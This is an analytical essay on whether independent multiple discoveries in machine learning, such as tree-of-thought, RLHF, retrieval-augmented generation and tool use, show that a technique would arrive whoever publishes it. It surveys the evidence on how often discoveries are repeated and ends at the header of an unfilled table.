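# Multiple independent discovery in machine learning: does it show that techniques arrive whoever publishes them?

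## The argument that a technique would have come anyway

A multiple independent discovery is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make without getting it from one another. Historians and sociologists of science call it a multiple. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or group made, as far as the record shows.

A small example from machine learning dates from May 2023 and involves language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it (the prompt), one word or piece of a word at a time. By 2023 researchers knew that a model often does better at arithmetic and logic if the prompt gets it to write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. They also knew that this practice has a weakness, which is that the model writes from left to right and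 carries on after a bad step.

Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, proposed a remedy in which the model extends a partial solution by one step, a checking program tests the result, and a controlling program sends the model back to an earlier point if the step was wrong or the search has stalled. Long, the sole author, worked at the company Theta Labs and tested the method on Sudoku. In the same month Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), at Princeton and Google DeepMind, proposed in *Tree of Thoughts* that a model should generate several candidate next steps, grade them, pursue the promising ones and backtrack from the others. One of their three test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4, then the state of the art, solved 4% of the games with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with their method.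 Yao and colleagues ran their experiments between 5 and 16 May and did not cite Long. They did cite two other recent papers that combine tree search with a model's own reasoning, and they describe one of these as concurrent.

Cases like this matter to a researcher who has found a way to make models more capable, but who fears that capability is already growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control it. The researcher has to decide whether to develop the method and whether to publish it. Machine-learning researchers usually announce a method in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, so competitors can read it the day it appears. The readers include the frontier labs, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train the most capable models. The researcher's decision seems much less weighty if three other groups are about to post the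 same method.

### The argument in six steps

People seldom write this reasoning out in full. Laid end to end, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers often find the same machine-learning technique more than once.
2. The separate finds really are the same technique.
3. The finders worked independently of one another.
4. So the technique was bound to appear.
5. So taking away any one contributor would have delayed it only slightly.
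6. So that contributor's decision to publish matters little.

Examples of repeated discovery are easy to find. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses data into a short random code and another rebuilds the data from it. The networks are awkward to train because the usual method traces how a small change in each parameter affects the result, and it cannot trace this through a random draw. Kingma and Welling therefore wrote the code as z = μ + σε, where the network supplies μ and σ and all the randomness comes from the outside noise ε, so the effect of each parameter can be traced through μ and σ. In January 2014 Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted a paper built on the same trick. In their revised text, Kingma and Welling acknowledge that paper and state that the other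 group's work "was developed independently of ours". They also credit Tim Salimans and David Knowles, who had used a similar device for a narrower purpose in 2013.

In 2022, according to *Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024), three groups concurrently proposed the idea behind rectified flow, a way of generating images by learning to move random noise to a finished picture along a straight path.

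These cases show that different groups sometimes discover the same technique independently. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people are more likely to notice and retell a coincidence than to remark that only one group found a technique.

Algebra can sometimes settle whether two discoveries are the same technique (premise 2), but other cases depend on judgment. For rectified flow, algebra nearly settles it. Each point on the path is a mixture x_t = α_t x* + σ_t ε of the picture x* and the noise ε. In the version by Yaron Lipman's group, α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, while in the version by Xingchao Liu's group, α_t = t and σ_t = 1 − t. Reversing time turns one path into the other. Tree-of-thought is harder to judge. Long's checker rejects any Sudoku board that breaks the rules, whereas Yao and colleagues have the language model judge its own partial solutions, and they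 single out this self-evaluation as new. Someone interested in backtracking will count one technique, but someone interested in self-evaluation may well count two.

The third premise, independence, is similarly loose. Nothing in the two tree-of-thought papers suggests that either group had seen the other's work. But both papers cite work on chain-of-thought prompting and the same handful of follow-ups to it, some only weeks or months old at the time. The groups plausibly worked independently of each other, but they depended on the same recent preprints.

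The remaining steps are inferences, and each depends on information that the record of dates does not contain. Going from "two groups found it" to "it was bound to appear" requires a view about which conditions led both groups to the technique and whether those conditions would have held anyway. Concluding that the delay would have been small requires an estimate of the replacement delay, which is how much later the technique would have appeared without the group that came first. This is easily confused with the gap, which is the time between the first and second independent appearances and can be read from the dates. Nobody observes the replacement delay, because the first group did publish and the other groups read its paper. The last step, from a small delay to "matters little", depends on what people do with the technique in the meantime and on whether the replacement would have been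 as good, or as safe, as the original.

### Whichever group publishes, or even if nobody does

When several groups discover a technique independently, this supports the claim that it would have arrived even if one of them had not published it. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the technique would have arrived even if nobody had published it.

In an invented example, three groups are going to finish the same technique in May, June and December of one year, and nobody else would get there until May two years later. Without the May group, the technique arrives in June, a month late. Removing only the June group or only the December group does not change the date, so the three separate effects add up to one month. Each group could truthfully say that its own choice hardly matters, but if none of the three groups existed, the technique would arrive two years late.

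Such a result is overdetermined, meaning that it has several sufficient causes and removing one leaves the result in place. This is reassuring for a single group wondering about the effect of its own preprint. It is much less reassuring for a community deciding on a norm, such as keeping capability-enhancing methods private, because a norm removes many contributors at once.

Withholding results also changes what later groups have to work with. The variational autoencoder, rectified flow and tree-of-thought all appeared in a field whose members publish nearly everything, and everyone who found them drew on that published work. If the early chain-of-thought papers had stayed inside a company, Long and Yao's group would have lost much of their common starting point. Several labs could also each find a method and keep it secret, leaving it unavailable to anybody else. Someone who thinks a technique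 would come even if nobody published therefore needs a further reason, usually that the problem is pressing and the solution fairly natural, so people would keep finding it.

### The argument in use

Paul Christiano relied on that further reason in the best-documented use of the argument among AI safety researchers. The technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, as a step towards aligning AI systems with what people want. Critics within the safety community argued that RLHF had mainly made language models more useful and profitable, and so had brought dangerous capabilities closer.

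Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He wrote that it would become more important, but that it was also becoming "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". He also called it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that nobody would use RLHF because nobody had thought of it.

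Christiano's post supports step 4 of the six-step argument by appealing to incentives, without naming a second group that had found RLHF independently. He argues that as models improve, the incentive to make them do what users ask grows, more people look for ways to do it, and several methods would work. In the discussion under the post, he added that the most likely world without RLHF is one where cruder substitutes work just as well. In one respect this is better support than a list of independent discoveries, because it gives a mechanism, but it is also harder to check.

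He recalled that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. So the idea he considered overdetermined by 2023 had been unfashionable when he took it up. That is consistent with "increasingly", but the claim needs a date, because the same technique can have a long replacement delay for someone who starts on it early and a short one for someone who starts five years later.

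One critic in the same discussion argued that if RLHF would have been developed anyway, other organisations without close ties to Christiano's circle should have RLHF teams. Besides OpenAI, the critic knew of only one capabilities-focused lab with an RLHF pipeline, Anthropic, and its staff overlapped substantially with OpenAI's earlier team. Christiano pointed to John Schulman's group at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. The critic was unconvinced because Schulman worked at the same company and shared some of the same safety motives. Independent teams would be the right kind of evidence, but their absence in early 2023 would not settle much, because once OpenAI had published, other labs had no occasion to show that they could have developed RLHF without OpenAI's work.

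A more general reply came three weeks after Christiano's post, on 15 February, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which the AI safety company Conjecture signed as an organisation. Its central argument is an analogy with markets, where prices come close to reflecting all the available information only if many informed people compete hard to make them do so. Conjecture argued that few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning and that they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so good ideas could go unused. "Don't assume that something seemingly obvious to you is obvious to everyone," it wrote. Conjecture allowed that RLHF, or something similar, might have come along eventually, so the reply does little to dispute Christiano's particular case and mainly objects to generalising from it. As a counterexample, the company offered chain-of-thought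 prompting, whose early history the two sides disputed. In the comments it went further and called the whole present approach to AI a historical contingency.

Conjecture also objected that progress compounds, so even a small early advance has large effects later. A reader commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* pointed out that this does not follow from the exponential growth Conjecture had drawn. If capability C grows according to dC/dt = kC, a sudden jump that multiplies C by a factor f makes every later level of capability arrive ln(f)/k sooner. This is the replacement delay, the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance, and compounding does not lengthen it. A curve that rises faster than an exponential could behave differently, but Conjecture did not argue for one.

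Conjecture's other objection was that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would add up. This objection is stronger than Conjecture's one sentence on it suggests. In the invented example above, removing all three groups had a far larger effect than the sum of the three separate effects. How much this counts against Christiano depends on who else would find the technique. He held that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people advancing AI. If many people outside the safety community would soon find a technique, little would change even if every safety researcher left it alone. But if the likely finders mostly know one another and listen to the same arguments, each may be assuming that their own work on it is harmless because the others would find it anyway.

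Even where the argument succeeds, it supports a fairly modest conclusion. An alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind noted in the comments on Conjecture's post that the argument is about the size of a harm, and that nobody could reasonably use it to recommend work whose only product is more capable AI. If it reduces the harm attributed to a researcher, it also reduces the benefit. A reader told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his own work on it must have been neutral. Christiano disagreed: "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and he thought this was the main kind of effect that anything has in most of science and engineering. That position is sensible, but it limits how far anyone can take step 6, because a researcher who claims credit for bringing a method forward has to accept that the harms came forward too.

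Developers of epistemic AI face this trade-off. Epistemic AI helps people find out what is true, for example by searching the literature, forecasting or checking arguments. A model that looks things up, reasons in steps and uses outside tools is a better research assistant, but it is also more capable at most other things. Before publishing a method that gives a model these abilities, developers have reason to ask whether the frontier labs would soon have it anyway and, if so, how much of the benefit they can still credit to their own work.

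## How often discoveries are made more than once

The six-step argument begins from the claim that researchers often find the same technique more than once. Sociologists have studied how often this happens for about a century, at first by collecting examples. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 multiple discoveries, which they said "could be extended considerably by further research" (quoted by the website Heleo). Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) describes a detailed study of 264 cases that he undertook with Elinor Barber. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found 1,434 cases after a decade of searching by hand. Merton believed that the history of science held thousands. He also noted that people had repeatedly rediscovered the importance of multiple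 discoveries, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

Lemley (2011), a law professor, made a much stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He wrote that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more teams invented "almost all of them" independently at nearly the same time. He was attacking the theory that patents reward inventions nobody else would have made. Besides Merton's work and the 1922 list, he cited evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits target people who developed the invention independently. He also retold the histories of famous inventions, such as the steamboat, which has eight claimants including Robert Fulton.

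None of this gives a rate. That would require dividing the number of repeated discoveries by the number of all discoveries, and Ogburn and Thomas collected only the repeated ones. If their cases (148, by Lemley's count) came out of 200 discoveries, nearly three quarters of discoveries would be multiples. If they came out of 100,000, the share would be about one in 700. A list that leaves out discoveries made only once cannot show that they are rare, although Lemley credits Ogburn and Thomas with finding that an inventor only rarely has an idea that others do not also develop. The lawsuit statistics similarly omit patents on things nobody else thinks of, because those patents produce no lawsuits against independent inventors.

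A catalogue of multiples is still useful for comparing them with one another. Merton reported that 92% of his 36 cases from before 1700 had led to a serious fight over who was first, against 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. He also wrote that historians usually know which scientists solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed, so the catalogues lack that information too.

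### Counting the singletons as well

To measure how often discoveries are made more than once, researchers have to choose a set of discoveries without regard to whether anyone repeated them, then look for repeats. *How common is independent discovery?*, a research review by the economist Matt Clancy, describes several attempts.

The oldest evidence is a survey from the spring of 1966, in which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another scientist had ever beaten them to a result. Of those who answered, 63% said this had happened at least once and 16% said it had happened more than once. These figures are shares of scientists, each of whom takes on many projects. To estimate the rate per project, Clancy uses another answer from the survey, in which 1.2% of respondents said somebody had already beaten them on their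 current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and the risk stays constant over the life of a project, then scientists are beaten on about 2.5% of their projects.

The career figure and the project figure are roughly consistent. A scientist who takes on 40 projects, each with a 2.5% chance of being scooped, has about a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. Each scooped project also has a rival that finished first, so if most of these cases involve two projects, around 5% of projects have a rival. These estimates all rely on scientists' own judgment that the rival result was the same as theirs.

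Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better records, from structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Before publishing a structure, a team normally deposits it in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the paper appears. The deposits therefore show when two teams were doing the same work before either could read the other's paper, and they cover nearly every structure in the field. For the years 1999 to 2017, Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. They treated closely related proteins as the same, so this figure can include results that were not identical.

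Painter and colleagues, whose 2020 study Clancy also describes, looked for new ideas entering the field of evolutionary medicine. They compiled the technical words in its papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for papers from 2007 to 2011 that introduced new ones. A new word in this field usually means somebody has borrowed a concept from elsewhere. Of the 3,488 new words that turned up again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of these words may have been introduced in two papers by the same author, and Clancy thinks 2 or 3% is a plausible figure for independent introductions.

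Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors keep citing side by side in the same brackets, because such papers probably report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and many of them had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. PubMed holds 29.3 million papers, so there are fewer than four pairs per 10,000 papers. But Bikard's method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers citing them together are available in full text. Clancy, who does not know how many papers qualify, argues that the rate must be well below 3% so long as at least one in a hundred does. That threshold seems too low, because if exactly one in a hundred qualifies, there are almost four pairs per 100 eligible papers. Bikard's pairs are therefore of little use for estimating how common twin discoveries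 are, though they are useful for studying what such discoveries are like.

The lowest figure comes from US patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to determine who had invented it first. There were 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy assumes that all of them involved independent invention, divides them by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years, and gets 0.02%.

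Clancy's other calculation from patent records gives a rate 400 times as high. In a sample of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting another application as not new. Some of those later applicants had only overlapped with the earlier patent and could narrow their claims. Allowing for them, Clancy estimates that people reinvented at most about 8% of the patented inventions over the following decade. He puts little weight on this number, since some applicants may have known the earlier patent and tried to work around it, while other would-be reinventors found it in a search and gave up. Any quoted rate of multiple invention needs to specify the event it counts, because an interference, the basis of the 0.02% figure, requires a formal contest between two applicants, whereas a rejection requires only that an examiner notice the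 resemblance, possibly many years later.

### Why famous inventions look different

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, found a far higher rate than any of these. He looked into the background of the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is reserved for those with a "profound, global, and enduring" effect on history. In 105 cases (55%) he found some kind of multiple effort, and in 72 (38%) at least two efforts had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The rate varied little over the period or between types of invention, such as chemical and mechanical.

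Potter took his inventions from a list that somebody else had drawn up for another purpose, so he could calculate what share of them had been made more than once, which Ogburn and Thomas could not do for theirs. Even his stricter figure is about 13 times the 2.9% that Hill and Stein found for proteins. Several differences between the two studies tend to make Potter's figure higher.

The most obvious is which discoveries they include. Potter's 190 inventions span 170 years, or little more than one a year for the whole world. Lemley notes that the US patent office issued 219,614 patents in 2010 alone. Even if every invention on Potter's list were a multiple, there would be far too few to affect the rate for patents in general. Repeated discoveries also appear to be more important on average. Among Hill and Stein's proteins, papers on those with several discoverers received 26 citations in five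 years, compared with 17 for the others. This fits the explanation that promising problems attract more people.

Potter also defines multiples broadly. His 105 cases include people who described a workable mechanism without building it and people who made a serious attempt and failed. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, when nobody could have built a working one with the materials available. Wilhelm Ostwald tried and failed to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later used successfully. Leaving out mere descriptions and failures reduces the count to 72, so this part of the definition explains only a modest share of the difference. Some of the resemblances are also fairly loose. Potter counts Charles Parsons's steam turbine of 1884 as a multiple invention because Gustaf de Laval had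 invented a different type of turbine two years earlier.

The studies also differ in how much time they allow between inventions. Painter and colleagues required two papers to introduce a word in the same year. Hill and Stein's method identifies teams that were already working before either had published. Potter set no such limit. Lilienfeld's patent came 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own, and Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, 28 years before Samuel Morse began work on his. Including such cases makes sense if the aim is to find out whether an invention depended on one person's idea, but they are much weaker evidence that a technique would have arrived a month later anyway.

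People have searched for the forerunners of famous inventions much more thoroughly than for those of ordinary ones. Historians and patent lawyers have spent well over a century looking for people who anticipated Alexander Graham Bell. Nobody has done this for the median patent, and Potter doubts that anyone could repeat his exercise on less important inventions, because most of them have not been written about. He did try to exclude efforts that depended on earlier ones. For instance, he did not count Thomas Hancock as an independent inventor of vulcanised rubber, because Hancock had apparently started by studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But he generally accepted claims of independence in the literature without much further checking.

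We can't say how much each of these differences contributes. Selection for importance probably contributes the most, and it is the explanation Potter favours. Clancy holds a compatible view. He thinks that most papers and patents have no backup discoverer, but that ideas people can see will be important often have several.

Clancy also warns that ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards may be less likely to be discovered more than once, since few people will have been looking for them. Potter replies that his list includes such discoveries, electrical induction for example, and that the overall rate is still high. He calls this weak evidence, because he did not separate the inventions whose importance was obvious beforehand from the rest. A very high rate among the obvious ones could make the overall rate high even if the rate among the others were low.

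Machine-learning examples of repeated discovery, such as the variational autoencoder and rectified flow, are discussed because they turned out to be important, so they resemble the inventions on Potter's list more than they resemble a random protein. A researcher with an unpublished method does not yet know whether it will prove important. If it is typical of machine-learning papers, and if the field resembles the sciences that Clancy covers, the chance that another group is finishing the same thing is a few per cent. If it is as important as chain-of-thought prompting, the chance may be several times higher.

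### Measuring the rate in machine learning

Machine learning may differ from those sciences because the field is crowded and moves quickly, and its researchers share code and test problems. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) tried to measure simultaneous discovery in machine learning directly, using 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences.

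Huang adapted a method that Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) developed and tried on physics in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. Their program uses a citation network to assign each paper a "future vector", a list of numbers that summarises which later papers build on it, directly or through other papers. Two papers have similar future vectors if later researchers use them in similar ways, as one would expect if both report the same discovery. Kim and colleagues looked for pairs of physics papers from the same year whose vectors were closest to each other and found 18,417, then checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries whose authors acknowledged the other group, and another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers.

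Huang's search began with 483,809 pairs of ICLR papers from the same year with very similar future vectors. Most of the resemblances were spurious. The program has little data on a paper with hardly any citations, and one of the two closest matches paired a paper on embedding networks with a paper on least-squares regression. Only 334 pairs remained after Huang removed those with a shared author and then those in which either paper had fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers. In 162 of these, each paper belonged to a recognisable topic, and only four of those pairs shared the same topic.

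Huang also used citations to test the full pool. A pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cited the other. Of all the pairs, 975 passed, or 0.20%. Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics.

The data do not support that conclusion. The 0.20% is a share of candidate pairs, most of them spurious, not a share of papers. The candidate pairs came from 22,302 papers. If the 975 pairs had no papers in common, they would involve 1,950 papers, or almost 9% of the total. The four pairs on the same topic involve at most eight papers, or 0.04%. There is also no physics rate to compare with either figure. The 34 out of 80 papers in Kim and colleagues' check show how often their method was right about highly cited papers it had already flagged, not how common simultaneous discovery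 is in physics.

Huang's test may also pick out the wrong pairs. It requires that neither paper cite the other, which rules out groups that acknowledge each other's work, as Kingma and Welling did when they revised their paper on the variational autoencoder. Two of the groups behind rectified flow, Lipman's and Liu's, presented their work at ICLR in 2023, so it should have been an easy case. Yet the only same-topic pair that Huang reports as confirmed consists of a paper on learning the measurements that determine whether a robot can fit objects together, and a benchmark for safe manipulation with robotic hands. These hardly look like the same discovery, though they may appeal to the same readers. The count also excludes any pair in which one group submits to ICLR and the other to a different conference.

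Huang's explanation for the low number may still be right. Preprints circulate months before a conference deadline, so a group that might have made a discovery in parallel reads about it and cites it instead. Merton used the term "forestalled multiples" for discoveries that others would have made if the first publication had not stopped them, and a field that posts everything online could have many of them. A low count of visible multiples would then be weak evidence of how many groups were on the way to the same result.

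*More of the same?* (2026) compared papers in eight fields, including machine learning, with papers from the preceding five years. On average across the fields, the share of a paper's text that closely matched an earlier passage rose from 0.432% in 2015–2020 to 1.343% in 2025. Human reviewers of a sample of matched pairs estimated that the later paper cited the earlier one 6.7% of the time. Independent rediscovery would produce uncited similarity of this kind, but so would copying, stock phrases and a shared writing assistant. The increase is therefore evidence that papers are becoming more alike, but not that more groups are independently finding the same things.

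A usable count for machine learning would need a random sample of papers, so that famous techniques did not dominate it, and an explicit rule for when two papers contain the same technique. The rule could follow *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares research proposals written by language models with human papers. *IdeaTaste* divides a document into the problem, the motivation, the proposed approach and the research plan, and checks each part separately against earlier papers. Doing the same here would distinguish groups that only work on the same problem from groups that reach the same solution. The count would also have to exclude follow-up papers by the same group, which raise the overlap among the human papers in *IdeaTaste*.

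ICLR's records would be a reasonable place to try this. Everyone submits by the same deadline, so if two submissions contain the same technique and neither group had posted a preprint, neither can have taken it from the other's paper. Researchers could draw a few hundred submissions at random, search that year's other submissions and recent preprints for the same techniques, and have specialists read the closest matches. This would still miss groups that gave up when somebody else's preprint appeared. Finding them would require asking people, as Hagstrom did in 1966, and a conference could include his question about current projects on its submission form.

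## When two results are the same technique: retrieval, browsing and tool use

The number of repeated discoveries someone counts depends on how similar two results must be to qualify as the same discovery. Potter treated two steam turbines of different types as a multiple, but an engineer interested in turbine design might call them two inventions. The same choice arises in machine learning, where it is easier to examine because researchers publish their methods as equations and often test them on the same public data.

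Two results can match at the level of the general idea, the mechanism or the working system. The general idea is what a technique does, stated in one sentence, such as "a language model looks things up before it answers". The mechanism is how it does this, in enough detail for a competent engineer to build it, including what the model looks up, how the text reaches the model and which parts of the system training adjusts. The working system is one particular program, with its own training data and scores. Multiple discoveries become rarer as the description gets more detailed, because results that share a general idea often have different mechanisms.

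Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up documents and uses them to answer, is a good test case. Five papers combined language models with searchable text between November 2019 and July 2020.

### Five ways to look things up

A language model keeps what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Facts stored this way are hard to update or trace to a source, and storing more of them takes a bigger model. An old remedy is to keep the facts outside the model as text. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy! using an external store of knowledge. In 2017 Danqi Chen and colleagues built DrQA, which fetched Wikipedia articles by matching keywords and then used a neural network to pick out the answer. The papers of 2019 and 2020 combined this kind of lookup with large language models already trained on a great deal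 of text.

In November 2019 Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, attached a lookup table to a finished language model. They ran the model once over a large text and stored two things at every position: the vector with which the model represents the preceding words, and the word that came next. To continue a new text, the program finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one. It turns the words that followed them into a set of probabilities, giving closer matches more weight, and mixes these with the model's own prediction:

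p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next word, and λ is the weight on the lookup. In one of their examples, the text ends "Having made a significant impact on the" and the correct next word is "development". The model alone gave this word a probability of 0.124, and the lookup gave it 0.998. With λ = 0.25, the best setting on that data, the mixture gives it about 0.34. The method, called kNN-LM after its k nearest neighbours, needs no training beyond the choice of λ. Khandelwal and colleagues took the mixing formula from a 2017 model by Edouard Grave and colleagues, which they describe as the most closely related earlier work.

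Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, posted in February 2020 from Google, had the model read whole passages instead of borrowing next words. One network turns the input into a vector and another does the same for each of about 13 million Wikipedia passages. The program fetches the passages whose vectors best match the input. A further network reads the input together with each passage z, and the system averages its predictions, weighting each passage by its relevance:

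p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|z,x) p(z|x)

Guu and colleagues trained the system by hiding words in ordinary text and having it fill them in. A passage's relevance score goes up when it makes the hidden words easier to predict than the average passage does, so the retriever learns which passages are useful without anyone labelling them. The passage vectors become outdated as the network that produces them learns, so a second program recomputed them about every 500 training steps. Guu and colleagues then trained the system to answer questions by marking the answer inside a retrieved passage. They named ORQA, a 2019 system that two of them had co-written, as the most direct comparison. It used a similar formula but kept its passage vectors fixed and lacked the training on hidden words. They also noted that it was unclear how to adapt kNN-LM's lookup to other tasks.

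Two papers from April 2020 supplied further pieces. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) introduced DPR, a retriever that learns from questions paired with passages that answer them. In *AmbigQA* (2020), Sewon Min and colleagues mainly studied questions with more than one right answer. As a baseline for later work, they built SpanSeqGen, which fetches 100 passages with a DPR-style retriever and ranks them by relevance. It then feeds the question and as many of the top passages as fit into BART, a text-generation model, which writes the answers.

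Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), most of them at Facebook AI Research, introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" a month later in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They too joined DPR to BART, but they trained the two together. One of their two versions uses REALM's formula, with p(y|z,x) now the probability that BART generates the whole answer y given passage z. The other can draw on a different passage for each word. They found that they could leave the passage vectors fixed, so training adjusts only BART and the question encoder. Because BART generates an answer instead of extracting one, it can be right even when no retrieved passage contains the answer. It was right in 11.8% of such cases on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had put to Google. Lewis and colleagues described REALM and ORQA as promising recent models that researchers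 had tried only on extracting answers.

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, July 2020) dropped the joint training and trained only the model that reads the passages and writes the answer. Its system, Fusion-in-Decoder, fetches 100 passages with an existing retriever and encodes each one separately, paired with the question. The decoder, which writes the answer, then draws on all of them at once. The system can handle so many passages because encoding them separately makes computing time grow in proportion to their number instead of its square. Izacard and Grave called RAG and SpanSeqGen the closest work to their own.

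All five systems are the same technique if the technique is defined as giving a language model a searchable store of text. If the model must also read the passages it retrieves, the definition excludes kNN-LM. If it must also write its own answer, the definition excludes REALM too. If the retriever and the generator must also be trained together, only RAG fits.

The count also depends on which requirement is given the most weight. Someone who cares most about joint training would pair RAG with REALM and leave out SpanSeqGen and Fusion-in-Decoder, even though those two generate written answers like RAG, and REALM does not. Anyone can therefore find either a multiple or a singleton here by choosing a description that yields it.

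Later writers have differed on which systems count as the same technique. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) puts kNN-LM, REALM and RAG in one family and credits RAG with making the approach popular. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines retrieval-augmented generation as enriching a model's input with relevant outside knowledge. Read strictly, that definition excludes kNN-LM, whose lookup changes only the model's output.

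### From a stored library to a search engine

These systems all searched a fixed collection of text, usually Wikipedia. Between July 2021 and March 2022, five papers connected language models to web search engines instead.

Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, trained one model to write a search query from a conversation and another to read the results and reply, in the manner of Fusion-in-Decoder. Their training data came from 9,633 conversations in which one partner could search the web. They presented their work as an extension of RAG, Fusion-in-Decoder and an earlier task in which people held conversations based on Wikipedia.

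In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and quote passages for later use. It learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The best version wrote 64 answers and returned the one ranked highest by a preference-predicting model of the kind used in RLHF. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues wrote that REALM and RAG had focused on improving retrieval, whereas WebGPT left retrieval to Bing and focused on using it well. They did not cite Komeili and colleagues. They thanked Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, along with Paul Christiano, who later called RLHF increasingly overdetermined.

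The following month, in *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google presented a model of the same name that drafts a reply before doing its research. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. The model sends a query, receives the answer 35 and rewrites the sentence. It can send several queries before it replies to the user. Thoppilan and colleagues discussed both earlier browsing papers, noting that Komeili and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the value of search but had put the search results into the model before it wrote anything.

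DeepMind posted two papers in March 2022. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) skipped the training and put Google results into the prompt, along with a few worked examples. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained their model, GopherCite, using human preferences much as OpenAI had. GopherCite passes the user's question to Google unchanged, reads long extracts from the results and backs its answer with a word-for-word quotation. Menick and colleagues reported that WebGPT and LaMDA came out while they were developing GopherCite, and called WebGPT "partly concurrent work".

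As with retrieval, fewer papers match as the description gets more specific. In all five papers, a language model answers with the help of a search engine. Three train the model to write its own queries (Komeili and colleagues, WebGPT and LaMDA). Of these, WebGPT and LaMDA can search again after seeing the first results, and only WebGPT can follow links and scroll. Comparing how the answers are supported gives a different pair, WebGPT and GopherCite, which both quote their sources and learn from human preferences.

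### Other tools

Language models can call outside programs other than search engines. LaMDA's toolset included a search engine, a calculator and a translator. The model wrote a single query without choosing a tool, and the toolset tried the query on all three and returned any results.

In May 2022, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from the company AI21 Labs, proposed a general design in which several neural models work alongside separate modules for knowledge and reasoning. TALM, which Google researchers posted later that month, trains a model to write a call to a tool and continue from the result. It adds the attempts that led to correct answers to its training set. ReAct, posted by researchers at Princeton and Google in October 2022, needs only a prompt with examples in which written reasoning alternates with actions such as a Wikipedia search. For Toolformer, posted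 in February 2023, researchers at Meta had a model insert trial tool calls into ordinary text and trained it on the calls that made the following words easier to predict.

TALM and Toolformer have similar mechanisms. In both, the model makes its own training examples, and a test of usefulness filters them. Toolformer's test also resembles REALM's, because both reward a lookup that improves the prediction of text, whether the lookup retrieves a passage (REALM) or calls a tool (Toolformer).

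The table lists all these systems by the month they first appeared online. No two are the same when compared as working systems.

| First posted | System and group | Mechanism | Level of match |
|---|---|---|---|
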